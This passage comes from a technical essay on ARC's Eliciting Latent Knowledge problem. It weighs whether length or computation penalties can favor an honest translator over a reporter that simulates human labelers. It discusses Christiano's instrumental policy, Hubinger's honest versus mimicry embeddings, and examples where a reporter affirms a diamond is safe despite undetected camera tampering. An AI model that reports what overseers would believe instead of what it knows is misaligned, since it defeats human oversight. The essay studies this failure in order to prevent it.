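When read-out takes little computation, engineers could try hiding random parts of the input, as some prize entrants proposed. The Alignment Research Center replied by describing a simulator that guesses, and such a simulator could also use the fact that labelers answer training questions only when they are confident. Suppose the last minute of a video is hidden and, to use invented numbers, a person who saw the rest would expect an 80 percent chance that the full video shows the diamond to be safe, a 5 percent chance that it reveals a theft, and a 15 percent chance that it leaves the labeler unsure. The simulator drops the last possibility and gives a probability of 80/85, or about 94 percent, that the labeler would call the diamond safe. It would give the same figure if the predictor represented a theft that no camera had caught.

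Reasoning about missing footage can be harder than reasoning about the full video, but ARC points out that any predictor working from the masked input faces the same difficulty. The predictor may already have done this inference, since V-JEPA 2 learns to fill in missing patches in its first stage of training. A simulator could treat the filled-in parts as its best guess at what the labeler saw. Masking therefore adds some inference but doesn't force the simulator to translate hidden facts.

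Other entrants wanted to restrict which of the predictor's variables the reporter could use. One way is to train another network to reconstruct the observations from the variables the reporter reads, and to penalize the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. ARC replies that sometimes a set of variables with a lower penalty will reveal what the human will believe but not what is true.

Another way is to train many reporters, each with variables deleted at random, in the hope that some keep enough to translate but not enough to simulate. This fails if simulation depends on far fewer variables than translation. Suppose simulation needs 10 particular variables, translation needs 1,000, and each variable has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving. All 1,000 survive about 37 percent of the time and all 10 about 99 percent of the time, so almost every reporter that could translate could also simulate.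 The assumption that simulation needs far fewer variables is less secure for a JEPA, where the picture is spread over hundreds of thousands of numbers, while a question about one object might depend on fewer.

Engineers could also compress the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that does the human simulation itself and stores only the resulting beliefs. ARC isn't sure this is computationally feasible, because the simplest version lists every possible world. It concedes that compression seems to make a bad reporter's job harder, and expects the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate the human in others.

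### One channel or every fact

Even when the simulator has to translate to find out what the human would see, it has to translate only what carries evidence to the labeler, such as light, surfaces and the inspector's position. It needs to translate the same things whatever the question is about, while a general translator has to handle every concept that a question might involve.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people ask about 10,000 concepts. Reading out the inspector's evidence involves 50 of them, and asking whether the diamond is in the vault involves 5. Each concept takes the same number of bits to translate, and that number rises as the predictor grows. The human's model takes a billion bits.

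| Bits per concept | General translator | Diamond-only translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁷ | 5 × 10³ | about 10⁹ |
| 10⁵ | 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁵ | 1.005 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁷ | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁹ | 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Read-out makes little difference for a general reporter. It raises the point at which a length penalty starts to favor the simulator from 100,000 bits per concept to about 100,500. If the reporter answers only the question about the diamond, however, read-out determines whether the simulator can ever be shorter than the translator. If read-out were free, the simulator would become shorter at 200 million bits per concept. If the simulator has to find an inspector, it is always longer, because it needs 50 concepts and the translator needs only 5.

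The second result depends on all concepts being equally hard to translate. The breaker could describe a predictor in which people and light are easy to translate but diamonds are hard, or could return to the predictor that outputs video. Either reply is enough under ARC's rules, so a complexity penalty still fails in the worst case, even with read-out.

A developer has more control over the setup than the breaker's opponent does. They could train a reporter for one narrow question, take the labels from inspectors, and stage episodes in which the camera is wrong. A length penalty might then favor honest translation even for a very large predictor. But the developer would also have to keep the inspectors' reports out of the predictor's output. Training the predictor to forecast those reports would be an obvious way to improve it, but the simulator would then again have to do little more than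 read them out.

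## Can the reporter borrow the predictor's own model of people?

A predictor that forecasts inspectors' reports must model, in some form, how inspectors turn what they see into sentences. The same is true of any predictor of a world in which people talk, type or press buttons. So far we have assumed that the simulator contains its own model of the labeler, which is a billion bits long in the invented example. If it could use the predictor's model of people instead, it would need only instructions for finding and using that model.

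### The instrumental policy

In posts from 2021 that preceded ARC's report, Christiano considered an AI trained both to do some task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. It might learn the intended policy, which is a direct translator, or an instrumental policy, which is a human simulator that gets its model of people from the predictor. Christiano called the second policy instrumental because it gives good answers only as a means to a low loss.

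Christiano expected the instrumental policy to be much simpler than the intended policy. Both policies contain the same world model. The intended policy must add rules connecting that model to natural language, and much of the meaning of natural language can't be compressed. The instrumental policy only has to point to one event, what gets entered in the training set, which the world model already predicts.

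In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the difficulty using a causal chain. A farm grows a strawberry, one person puts it on a pedestal, and a second person sees it, classifies it and presses a button. The engineers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but their data records the button press. An AI that models the whole chain has a variable for the button press, which matches every label, including those where the second person was fooled. According to Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky focuses on such labeling errors and on the overseer's place inside the predictor's world model, while their own focus is the simplicity of the human's model.

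Borrowing the predictor's model of people would greatly lower the crossing point, H / f, because the length of the pointer would replace H, the length of the human's model. With Christiano's illustrative figure of 1,000 bits for the pointer, and a translator still 0.1 percent as long as the predictor, the crossing point falls from 10¹² bits to 10⁶. Any predictor that contains a billion-bit model of people is already far past that point.

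### The honest reporter can borrow too

This arithmetic assumes that only the simulator borrows from the predictor. Evan Hubinger examined that assumption in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano. He compared two ways of getting answers from a system that deduces statements from a world model. The "honest embedding" translates the question into the system's internal language and the deduced answer back into words. The "mimicry embedding" treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a deduced statement about how a human would reply.

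The mimicry embedding is much shorter than the honest embedding if both are specified from scratch. But both are attached to a world model, and a world model that includes people should include a lot of information about what their words refer to. Hubinger thought it very plausible that the honest embedding could reuse enough of this information to make up the whole difference in length. The two would then be equally long, and something else would still have to favor honesty.

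He also described two cases in which the honest embedding would not become as simple as the mimic. If the world model represents people as neurons, there may be no easy way to read off what their words mean, even though the model can predict what they will say. If it instead represents human reasoning at a high level, including the mistakes, the simplest way to copy the human's use of language would copy the mistakes too, and the "honest" embedding would give the same answers as the mimic. Because of these cases, Hubinger assumed for the rest of the analysis that a simplicity preference alone would not be enough.

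### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano had proposed changing the training process so that the honest policy's extra complexity would be offset by a reduction elsewhere. The honest policy specifies people and language separately, although knowing one reveals much about the other. The instrumental policy specifies people and derives language from them. Christiano wanted to specify language first and use it to narrow down the possible models of people.

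In this proposal, the network has two outputs, called heads, one honest and one instrumental, that share a world model. Training sets the parameters in two stages. The first sets both heads and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second sets the rest, on the condition that the heads agree on the training questions. This is like drawing the second-stage parameters at random and discarding every draw in which the heads disagree. If a fraction g of the draws is kept, the condition makes each of them 1/g times as probable, which saves log₂(1/g) bits. For example, keeping one draw in 1,024 saves 10 bits.

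In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the honest head takes 10,000 and the instrumental head takes 1,000. An ordinary simplicity preference favors the instrumental policy, which takes N + 1,000 bits in total, over the honest one, which takes N + 10,000. The two-headed network needs N + 11,000 bits before any saving. But when the second stage draws people at random, perhaps only one draw in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ contains people who use language as the honest head does. Requiring the two heads to agree then saves 10,000 bits, which brings the total down to N + 1,000, the same as the instrumental policy. This assumes that randomly drawn people are no more likely to use language correctly than a randomly drawn head.

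Simply preferring simpler networks can't achieve this saving in practice, because the finished network would have to store the condition and search for parameters that satisfy it every time it answered a question. Christiano's method does the search once, during training.

To break the tie, he added a more careful labeling process, which might involve extra cameras, several people and AI assistance. The heads have to agree only on a small set of questions that the simple process labels correctly. The head that gives the answers must also fit a larger set, which includes some questions where the careful process catches the simple one in a mistake. A head that predicts the simple process fails on those. Christiano supposed that a head predicting the careful process would take 2,000 bits, which gives these totals:

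| Head that gives the answers | Head it must agree with | Bits for both heads | Bits saved | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | predicts simple labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| honest | predicts careful labels | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| predicts careful labels | honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| predicts careful labels | predicts careful labels | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The honest answerer in the first row has the lowest total. A pair of heads, one predicting careful labels and the other simple labels, could have an even lower total if their agreement saved enough bits. Christiano hoped this would save fewer than 1,000 bits, since the two kinds of label usually match anyway. He called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

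The last step was to keep the labels from penalizing honest answers. Christiano suggested training only on comparisons where people are confident that one answer is worse than another. Some labeling mistakes would do no harm. If a chair is hidden from the labeler and the AI doesn't know about it either, a wrong count of the chairs gives the instrumental policy no advantage.

### Why the savings fail

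The two-stage method rewards any condition that the first stage imposes on the second, even one unrelated to honesty. Hubinger looked for dishonest models that could exploit this. One leaves the whole world model to the second stage and requires it to predict one part of each training input from another. Very few world models can do that, so the reward is huge. An honest model could impose the same condition and also require its heads to agree, but agreement would then add little reward, because a world model that predicts the data so well probably already contains people who use language correctly. Hubinger called this problem dataset conditioning and thought it was probably the most fatal to the original proposal.

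To fix this, he proposed requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training inputs. To get the same saving, a dishonest model would then have to specify which inputs are real, which might take about as many bits as the world model itself. Digital signatures could provide a shortcut, since a short program can recognize documents signed with a known key. Hubinger suggested testing the heads with an adversary that has never seen the training data and so can't produce a signed document, but he doubted that anyone could train such an adversary in practice.

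Testing all inputs also means testing some that people will be wrong about, so the heads should have to agree only on questions that a human ought to understand. If the network's own model of people determines which questions those are, a model of someone who understands nothing satisfies the condition automatically. Hubinger called this "humans with rocks for brains". If such a model takes 50 bits to specify, about one draw in 2⁵⁰ survives for this reason alone, so the condition can't reduce the honest head's 10,000 bits by more than about 50. Hubinger judged the problem "basically fatal" to the patched version, unless someone could define a large set of basic questions without referring to a model of people. He didn't think that would be especially hard.

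Other problems looked easier to solve. The network may have to use bits to decide which parameters belong to which stage, and Hubinger suggested architectures that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size. A condition such as logical consistency may also save some of the same bits as agreement between the heads, and he thought imposing several conditions in sequence might help. The second stage could also choose people who avoid complicated situations. For example, if the people in the model never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't need to specify what they would do in such a life. Hubinger adapted a suggestion of Christiano's that removes much of the incentive to simplify people like this, but his version only doubled the penalty for doing so, which might not be enough.

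Christiano and colleagues kept the same basic structure in their penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. Someone who knows the human's model can learn a lot about the predictor from a dictionary between the human's concepts and the predictor's. The dictionary's bits might therefore do "double duty", defining the reporter and shortening the description of the predictor. This can't help much if the predictor's description is already short.

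### Why ARC set borrowing aside

By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues no longer treated borrowing as the main threat, though they thought borrowing was almost inevitable if engineers trained the predictor and reporter together. They gave two reasons. First, a reporter that can't use the predictor's knowledge of people could model people on its own, which may still be simpler than translating. Preventing this would take a method that relies on something other than simplicity, and the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects. They concluded that the self-contained simulator was the harder problem. Second, the self-contained simulator is a more general counterexample because it doesn't require the predictor to model people at all.

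These are good reasons for someone designing a training method that must survive every counterexample. They don't support the counterargument, which has to show that both kinds of simulator require substantial resources. The argument that people are complicated applies only to the self-contained simulator.

A reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may also need fewer labeled examples, which would make it easier to keep errors out of the training set. But Christiano and colleagues warn that this sharing could favor imitating human labelers. They also expect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where such a reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

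Christiano and colleagues also considered whether the presence of people inside the predictor could make the problem easier. A predictor that models people can't be extremely short, so a translator that also helped specify the predictor would have something to shorten. They were "quite skeptical" that this would help, because a simulator specifies how people answer questions just as fully as a translator does and can shorten that part of the predictor equally well. For example, suppose the predictor uses a billion bits for people and a million for everything else, while the translator takes two billion bits and the simulator one billion. If either reporter makes the billion bits for people unnecessary, the translator is still a billion bits longer, and it can recover at most a million of them by shortening the rest of the predictor. They expect other attempts to exploit the overlap to be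 "treading water" in the same way.

### Finding the labeler in an unfamiliar ontology

The rest of this section applies borrowing to the counterargument, and the reasoning is not ARC's or Hubinger's. A reporter could borrow by inspection, reading the labeler's beliefs off the predictor's internal state. If the predictor's ontology is unfamiliar, those beliefs may be as hard to find as the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology, without reference to what individual people want or believe. It should predict well what individuals will say, but it may have no variable for what the labeler thinks about the vault.

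Hubinger's predictor that represents people as neurons poses a similar problem. A translator for it has to recognize a diamond, a fairly regular arrangement of carbon, while a simulator that borrows by inspection has to recognize a particular belief about a diamond in the activity of billions of cells. For a narrow question, recognizing the belief could easily take more bits than translation. The counterargument is plausible here because the simulator must translate something at least as complicated as the fact in question.

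But if the predictor can output the labeler's words, a simulator doesn't need to find the belief. It can give the predictor an input in which the labeler watches the video and someone asks whether the diamond is in the room, then read the predicted reply. The instructions for doing this depend on the format of the predictor's inputs and outputs, so their length need not grow with the predictor or depend on its ontology. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictors of this general kind, which people can condition to predict the outputs they want.

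ARC's rules make it hard to dismiss such queries as a special case. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, and Christiano and colleagues consider it sufficient evidence of understanding if the model can predict human answers to essentially arbitrary hypothetical questions. A predictor that can do this has the ability a reporter would need to borrow to simulate human labelers.

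Real predictors may not have a model of people that the reporter could borrow. A model trained only on silent footage of the vault has seen few people answer questions. Because the footage has no sound, the simulator would also have to set up a scene where the labeler writes the answer on a card and holds it up to the camera. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts representations of a robot arm's surroundings and produces no text for a reporter to read.

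### What a query costs to run

The predictor's original forecast covers the vault but usually not the labeler's reply to a new question. To get that reply, the simulator has to run the predictor again on the new input. A language model that produces its output one word at a time needs another pass for each word.

Suppose a forecast takes 10¹⁵ steps and the translator takes 0.1 percent as many, or 10¹². A query that needs one full run of the predictor is then a thousand times slower than translation. If the translator's share of the computation stays the same as the predictor grows, so does this ratio. A penalty on running time would therefore favor the translator over this simulator at every size, but a penalty on length would favor the simulator.

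If the penalty covers both program length and running time, the result depends on how heavily time counts. Demski's measure of knowledge adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Using this measure as a penalty, with Christiano's lengths for the two heads, would give the translator about 10,040 bits (10,000 + 40) and the borrowing simulator about 1,050 (1,000 + 50). Running a thousand times longer adds only ten bits. For the second run to affect the result, engineers would have to penalize each step or set a strict time limit.

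The second run may also need much less computation than the first. If the predictor uses less computation on easier scenes, forecasting a person in front of a screen could take far fewer steps than forecasting a sophisticated theft. The computation needed for the query might then stop growing while the translator's kept rising with the size of the predictor, so simulation would again be faster once the predictor was large enough. This would not happen with a network that uses the same amount of computation for every forecast.

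Sometimes the simulator wouldn't need another run. The original forecast might include the owner watching the live video and remarking that the diamond looks safe. The SmartVault's search procedure also runs its rating model on every candidate plan, and a reporter with access to those predicted ratings would have much of what it needs to predict whether a person would think the diamond was safe.

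Developers can close off many of these routes. They can freeze the predictor before training the reporter, so that training can't alter the predictor to compute the labeler's reply in advance. They can also give the reporter only the predictor's internal state for the original forecast, with no access to the rating model and no way to start another run. The reporter could still copy parts of the predictor, but those parts would count toward its length. Under these restrictions, a simulator must either extract the labeler's beliefs from the predictor's state or contain its own model of the labeler, which would add back the billion bits that borrowing was supposed to save.

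## How much computation does it take to work out what the human would conclude?

A simulator that contains its own model of the labeler still has to reason with that model, and better reasoning takes longer. A copying simulator reproduces the labeler's actual reasoning, including its limits and mistakes. A best-effort simulator uses the human's model of the world but does the best inference it can with the computation available. An ideal simulator would do perfect inference in that model and always give the answer specified by Christiano's HumanAnswer formula.

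Suppose a shadow crosses the vault floor for a fraction of a second and the labeler overlooks it. The copying simulator reproduces that mistake. The best-effort simulator would probably detect the shadow and check a few possible causes, and the ideal simulator would evaluate every possible cause. None of the three would detect a theft that depends on the unknown fact about transistors, because the human's model doesn't contain that fact.

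The ideal simulator may need more steps than any computer could carry out, so it is easy to argue that it takes a lot of computation. This is harder to argue for the copying simulator, because a person has already done the same reasoning in a known amount of time.

### The labeler's own effort as a ceiling

To turn that time into a number of operations, we need an estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate. One is to work out how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. Another is to start with the computation existing programs use to imitate part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second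 is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software.

At that rate, ten minutes of thought takes 600 × 10¹⁵, or 6 × 10¹⁷, operations. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² operations per token. Ten minutes of a labeler's thought therefore takes about as much computation as the model uses for 300,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

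The brain estimate is very uncertain, and the result changes in proportion:

| Operations per second | Carlsmith's view of the figure | Ten minutes of thought | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | low end of the plausible range | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | more likely than not enough | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | high end of the plausible range | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 30 million |
| 10²¹ | less than a 10 percent chance that more is needed | 6 × 10²³ | 300 billion |

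Other estimates differ mainly because they address a different question. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second for emulating a brain at three levels of physical detail. It also lists Drexler's estimate of less than 10¹⁵, which he based on comparing AI systems with brains on narrow tasks. A copying simulator has to reproduce the labeler's answers but not the chemistry of the labeler's neurons, so the lower, task-based figures are the relevant ones.

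Counting operations also leaves out memory. According to *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips, rather than processing power. These limits matter less for a reporter that only imitates answers, but a simulator that uses few operations per question could still be slow if it had to fetch a lot of stored information.

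A developer could run the 6 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to simulate ten minutes of human thought for a question. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that a graphics processor costing about $10,000 performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the simulation would take 100 minutes on one. But a penalty on running time favors whichever is faster, the simulator or the translator. In the earlier invented example, the predictor's forecast takes 10¹⁵ operations and the translator takes 10¹², so the simulator would take 600,000 times as long as the translator. If the translator always takes 0.1 percent as many operations as the forecast, the simulator becomes faster only when a single forecast takes more than 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

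The real crossing point is probably much lower. People find the training questions easy, and a labeler who answers in five seconds uses about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which lowers the crossing point to forecasts that take 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Much of the labeler's brain also handles things that don't affect the answer, such as posture and breathing, so a program that left these out could be faster still. But the estimate shows only that a program of about this speed probably exists. Carlsmith warns repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create, and gradient descent might find only slower versions.

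The upper limit on the computation needed for inference doesn't rise with the size of the predictor. That computation could therefore protect the translator against a copying simulator for predictors of moderate size, but not for every predictor.

### When the vault's operator supplies the labels

Engineers can choose labels that a copying simulator gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then answer the questions about what happened. Because the operator chose the actions in order to tamper with the camera, the answers are correct even where an onlooker would be deceived.

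Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An onlooker who studies the same actions and video happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of their use, and concludes that the camera is working. If onlookers think of three vulnerabilities at random, they miss the right one 97 percent of the time. A simulator that copies an onlooker makes the same errors, so it has a higher loss than a translator that reports the tampering.

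Copying the operator instead would not restore the upper limit on computation. The operator started from an idea and worked out actions to carry it out, which may have taken ten minutes. The reporter has only the actions and the video, and inferring the idea from them can take far longer.

ARC therefore replaced the copying simulator in its counterexample with one that reasons better. An ideal simulator would check for all one hundred vulnerabilities and recognize number 9, but perfect inference is computationally intractable. Christiano and colleagues therefore settled on a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's model. They argue that it would give a wrong answer in training only when the predictor had failed to recognize the tampering, in which case the translator would be wrong too. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a normal picture,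 it must have identified the vulnerability, and they expect the reporter to identify it as well.

That last step may not hold, because the predictor found the vulnerability using its own concepts, and finding it again using the labeler's concepts could take much more work. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge important subtleties in the argument.

The computation needed could grow quickly. If checking for one vulnerability takes as much computation as ten minutes of human thought, checking for a hundred takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If operators combine three of these vulnerabilities in each plan, there are 161,700 combinations, and checking them one by one takes about 10²³ operations. A well-designed simulator would need fewer operations because it would look at which parts of the software the actions touch, but there would no longer be a guarantee that some person's ten minutes of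 thought was enough.

| Simulator | What it needs besides the human's model | Time per question | Labels it can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | the labeler's habits and mistakes | at most about the labeler's own effort | an onlooker's, errors included |
| Best-effort | a good method of approximate inference | enough to catch the tampering the predictor catches | an operator's, except where the predictor is fooled too |
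| Ideal | a short statement of exact inference | possibly longer than any computer could run | an operator's |

Labels from operators don't make the best-effort simulator honest. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a human operator ever carried out the transistor attack, it would probably be by accident, and the operator would be as surprised as the onlookers. A reporter that has learned to predict operators' answers may therefore still answer that the diamond is safe.

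### Why some inference is easy

The amount of computation a best-effort simulator needs depends on how hard inference in the human's model is. Listing every possible history gives a misleading impression of that difficulty, as an example from *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows. A climatologist in 2799 has no weather records for the summer of 2020 but has found a diary that records how many ice creams its writer ate each day. The climatologist wants to work out which days were hot and which were cold. In the example's model, each day's weather depends only on the previous day's weather, and the number of ice creams depends only on that day's weather.

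The diary gives 3, 1 and 3 ice creams for three days. There are eight possible sequences of weather, and one could compute the probability of each. The forward algorithm instead keeps two running numbers, one for each kind of weather. The first day is hot with probability 0.8, and people eat three ice creams on 40 percent of hot days and 10 percent of cold ones, so the algorithm starts with

hot: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

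cold: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

A hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6 and a cold day with probability 0.5. One ice cream has a probability of 0.2 on a hot day and 0.5 on a cold day. For the second day, this gives

hot: (0.32 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.0404

cold: (0.32 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.069

Each number is the total probability of all the histories that end in the same weather. The algorithm can combine these histories because the next day's weather depends only on the current day's. The same step for the third day gives about 0.0235 for hot and 0.0051 for cold, so the probability that the third day was hot is 0.0235 / 0.0286, or about 82 percent.

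With N possible states and T steps, there are Nᵀ histories, but the forward algorithm takes on the order of N²T operations. For two states and thirty steps, that is about 120 operations, compared with 2³⁰ histories. The exact number of multiplications depends on how they are counted. The formulas in *Finding the probability of an observation III* give 240 for the forward algorithm and about 131 billion for direct enumeration.

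This also weakens the earlier objection that the simulator in ARC's Game of Life example has too many histories to check. If each change in an Active object depends only on the previous one and shows up in the block count, a simulator can follow the object for thirty steps with a few hundred operations.

The algorithm saves less computation when many such objects interact. If each object can affect all the others at every step, the algorithm has to track every combination of their states. Two objects have 4 combinations, and thirty steps take about 480 operations. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations and take about 31 million operations. Thirty objects have about a billion combinations and take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is more than fifty times the estimate for ten minutes of human thought. A person watching thirty interacting objects follows a few of them and ignores the rest, and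 a copying simulator can do the same.

The time needed for exact inference in a Bayes net depends on its treewidth, roughly the number of variables an algorithm has to handle together. A simple chain has a treewidth of 1. When treewidth is small, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved that small treewidth is also necessary for efficient inference if the algorithm has to accept arbitrary networks. Their proof assumes that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. They add that some networks with large treewidth may have another structural property that a specialized algorithm could exploit.

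### Why inference is hard in general

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works because a Bayes net can encode a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of values for the yes-or-no variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. In the Bayes net, a coin toss decides each variable, and a final variable has the same truth value as the formula. The formula has a solution exactly when the final variable has a nonzero probability of being true. A fast algorithm for exact inference in all Bayes nets would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and with them every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

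A reporter doesn't need exact probabilities, but approximating them is hard too. If the true probability is p, one might accept any answer between p − ε and p + ε, or any answer between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that both kinds of approximation are NP-hard in general, and that no efficient randomized algorithm can compute either unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Roth showed in 1996 that the second kind, approximation within a factor, is as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem, which theorists believe is much harder than finding one.

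These proofs depend on probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which let a network behave like a logic circuit. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby noted that the hardness holds even with only one observed variable, if the network may contain such extreme probabilities. They also found a fast randomized algorithm for networks without them. Huggins describes the condition as a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable takes a given value, depending on the variables that point to it. The ratio is 9 for an alarm that rings in 90 percent of burglaries and on 10 percent of quiet nights, and infinite for an alarm that never makes a mistake.

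Christiano's idealized human is a difficult case because, in the HumanAnswer formula, each course of events produces exactly one set of observations, so the probability of any observation given a course of events is either 0 or 1. Objects also move approximately by Newton's laws, which leaves little to chance. A labeler who allowed for blurry pictures and unreliable cameras would have less extreme probabilities, and Dagum and Luby's algorithm might then apply. An ordinary, uncertain person may therefore be easier to simulate than a perfectly confident one with the same concepts.

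A reporter may also need only a yes-or-no answer about whether the diamond is safe, not a probability. Huggins notes that some distributions are easy to sample from but have probabilities that are hard to calculate. A simulator could therefore sample a few explanations of the video and use the majority answer. In the earlier invented example, the labeler gives a concealed theft a probability of about one in 99,000, so even a few samples would almost certainly produce the labeler's answer.

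### What hardness implies for typical questions

The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every Bayes net, but a particular question about a particular net may still be easy. The nets in the proofs encode difficult logic puzzles, whereas a question about a diamond on a pedestal may involve only a few variables, each strongly tied to what the video shows.

When an onlooker supplies the label, a confident answer shows that a person could reach it in a few seconds or minutes, so some computation of about that size is enough. The theorems don't apply to the copying simulator, because it reproduces the person's shortcuts and doesn't do exact inference. The theorems become relevant when the labels come from someone who knows more than the video reveals, such as the vault's operator.

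The theorems also describe how computation grows with the size of the network, but the human's network has a fixed size, so exact inference in it would take a constant amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues still consider it implausible that exact inference is feasible, because the world contains inference problems of exponential difficulty. The constant could be so large that nobody could build a predictor big enough for simulation to take less computation by comparison.

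Their extreme case is an encrypted text. A labeler may know how the cipher works, so the human's model determines which message is likely, and an ideal simulator would find it. However, a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁵ of them per second would need about 10¹⁶ years to try them all, so a best-effort simulator would have to give up.

An operator could easily create such a question by writing a sentence, encrypting it and asking the reporter what it said. The operator's label would be correct, and the simulator would get the question wrong. But a predictor without the key couldn't decrypt the text either, so the translator, which can only report what the predictor knows, would also get it wrong. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the translator would correctly answer any questions that the simulator couldn't.

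The translator has an advantage only on questions that are hard to answer in the human's model but not hard for the predictor. Suppose the predictor has learned that the vault's random-number generator produces only 5,000 different keys, a fact no person knows. It could try all of them and read the message, while a simulator that treated every key as equally likely could not. But the simulator could catch up by adding this one fact to its copy of the human's model. The translator would keep its advantage only if the training data contained many such problems, each depending on different knowledge. Engineers can therefore use the difficulty of inference in training only if they can produce those problems.

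### Learned shortcuts

A simulator can contain a network that has learned to go directly from observations to probable causes, so it doesn't have to work out each answer from scratch. Researchers call this amortized inference, because the computation done in training is spread over all later questions.

In the autoencoder version of ARC's predictor, one network forecasts a list of numbers z and another turns z into video. Christiano and colleagues also describe a third network, which sees the whole episode, including the second part of the video, and outputs probable values of z. It does this in one pass, so the system doesn't have to search for values of z that explain each video. The same kind of network could take a video and a list of actions and output what a person would believe about the vault.

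Training can greatly reduce the computation needed per question. Carlsmith cites figures for ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A penalty on a reporter's running time counts only the operations it uses to answer, so a simulator that relied mostly on computation done during training would largely avoid the penalty.

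But learned shortcuts take parameters to store. At the extreme, a simulator could look up every answer in a table. For thirty yes-or-no readings, a table with a one-bit answer for each possible set of readings takes 2³⁰ bits, about the size of the entire human model in the earlier invented example. Using it saves only the few hundred operations of the forward algorithm. For sixty readings, the table would take more than 10¹⁸ bits. Neural networks need far less space when similar observations have similar answers, but they also need more parameters as the number of unrelated cases grows.

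Extra computation can also make up for a shortage of memory. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the connections between neurons. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Suppose a simulator has a separate detector for each of the hundred vulnerabilities, and each detector takes a million bits to store and a billion operations to run. Together the detectors add 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the length of the human's model, and reduce the work per question from 6 × 10¹⁹ operations to 10¹¹. The simulator would then be faster than the translator in the earlier example, which takes 10¹² steps. The crossing point for a penalty on length would rise only slightly, from predictors of 10¹² bits to 1.1 × 10¹² bits.

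If operators combine three vulnerabilities and each combination needs its own detector, the 161,700 detectors would take about 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, and the crossing point would rise to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. Training might not produce these detectors, because with 10,000 labeled attacks, each single vulnerability could appear a hundred times, but at least 94 percent of the combinations would never appear. The simulator would have to find a general method for recognizing combinations, which might be as simple as running three of the single-vulnerability detectors.

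A simulator can save more computation when the inference problems have more in common. People also rely on common patterns. An experienced guard, for example, recognizes a picked lock at a glance because of years of practice. A simulator that copies the guard has to store the results of that practice, which makes it longer than a bare statement of the guard's beliefs but much faster than reasoning from them. A well-designed cipher leaves no pattern for a network to learn, so even a very large store of shortcuts would not help a simulator read an encrypted message.

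## Can a penalty on computation make honest translation the cheaper option?

A penalty on length favors the simulator once the predictor is large enough, because the translator may keep growing with the predictor while the human's model stays the same size. Penalizing running time looks more promising, because a simulator has to infer each answer, while a translator may only have to look it up. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter's computation time. They found a weakness in this proposal, but it left them much more hopeful than the weaknesses in earlier proposals had.

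### Charging for each step

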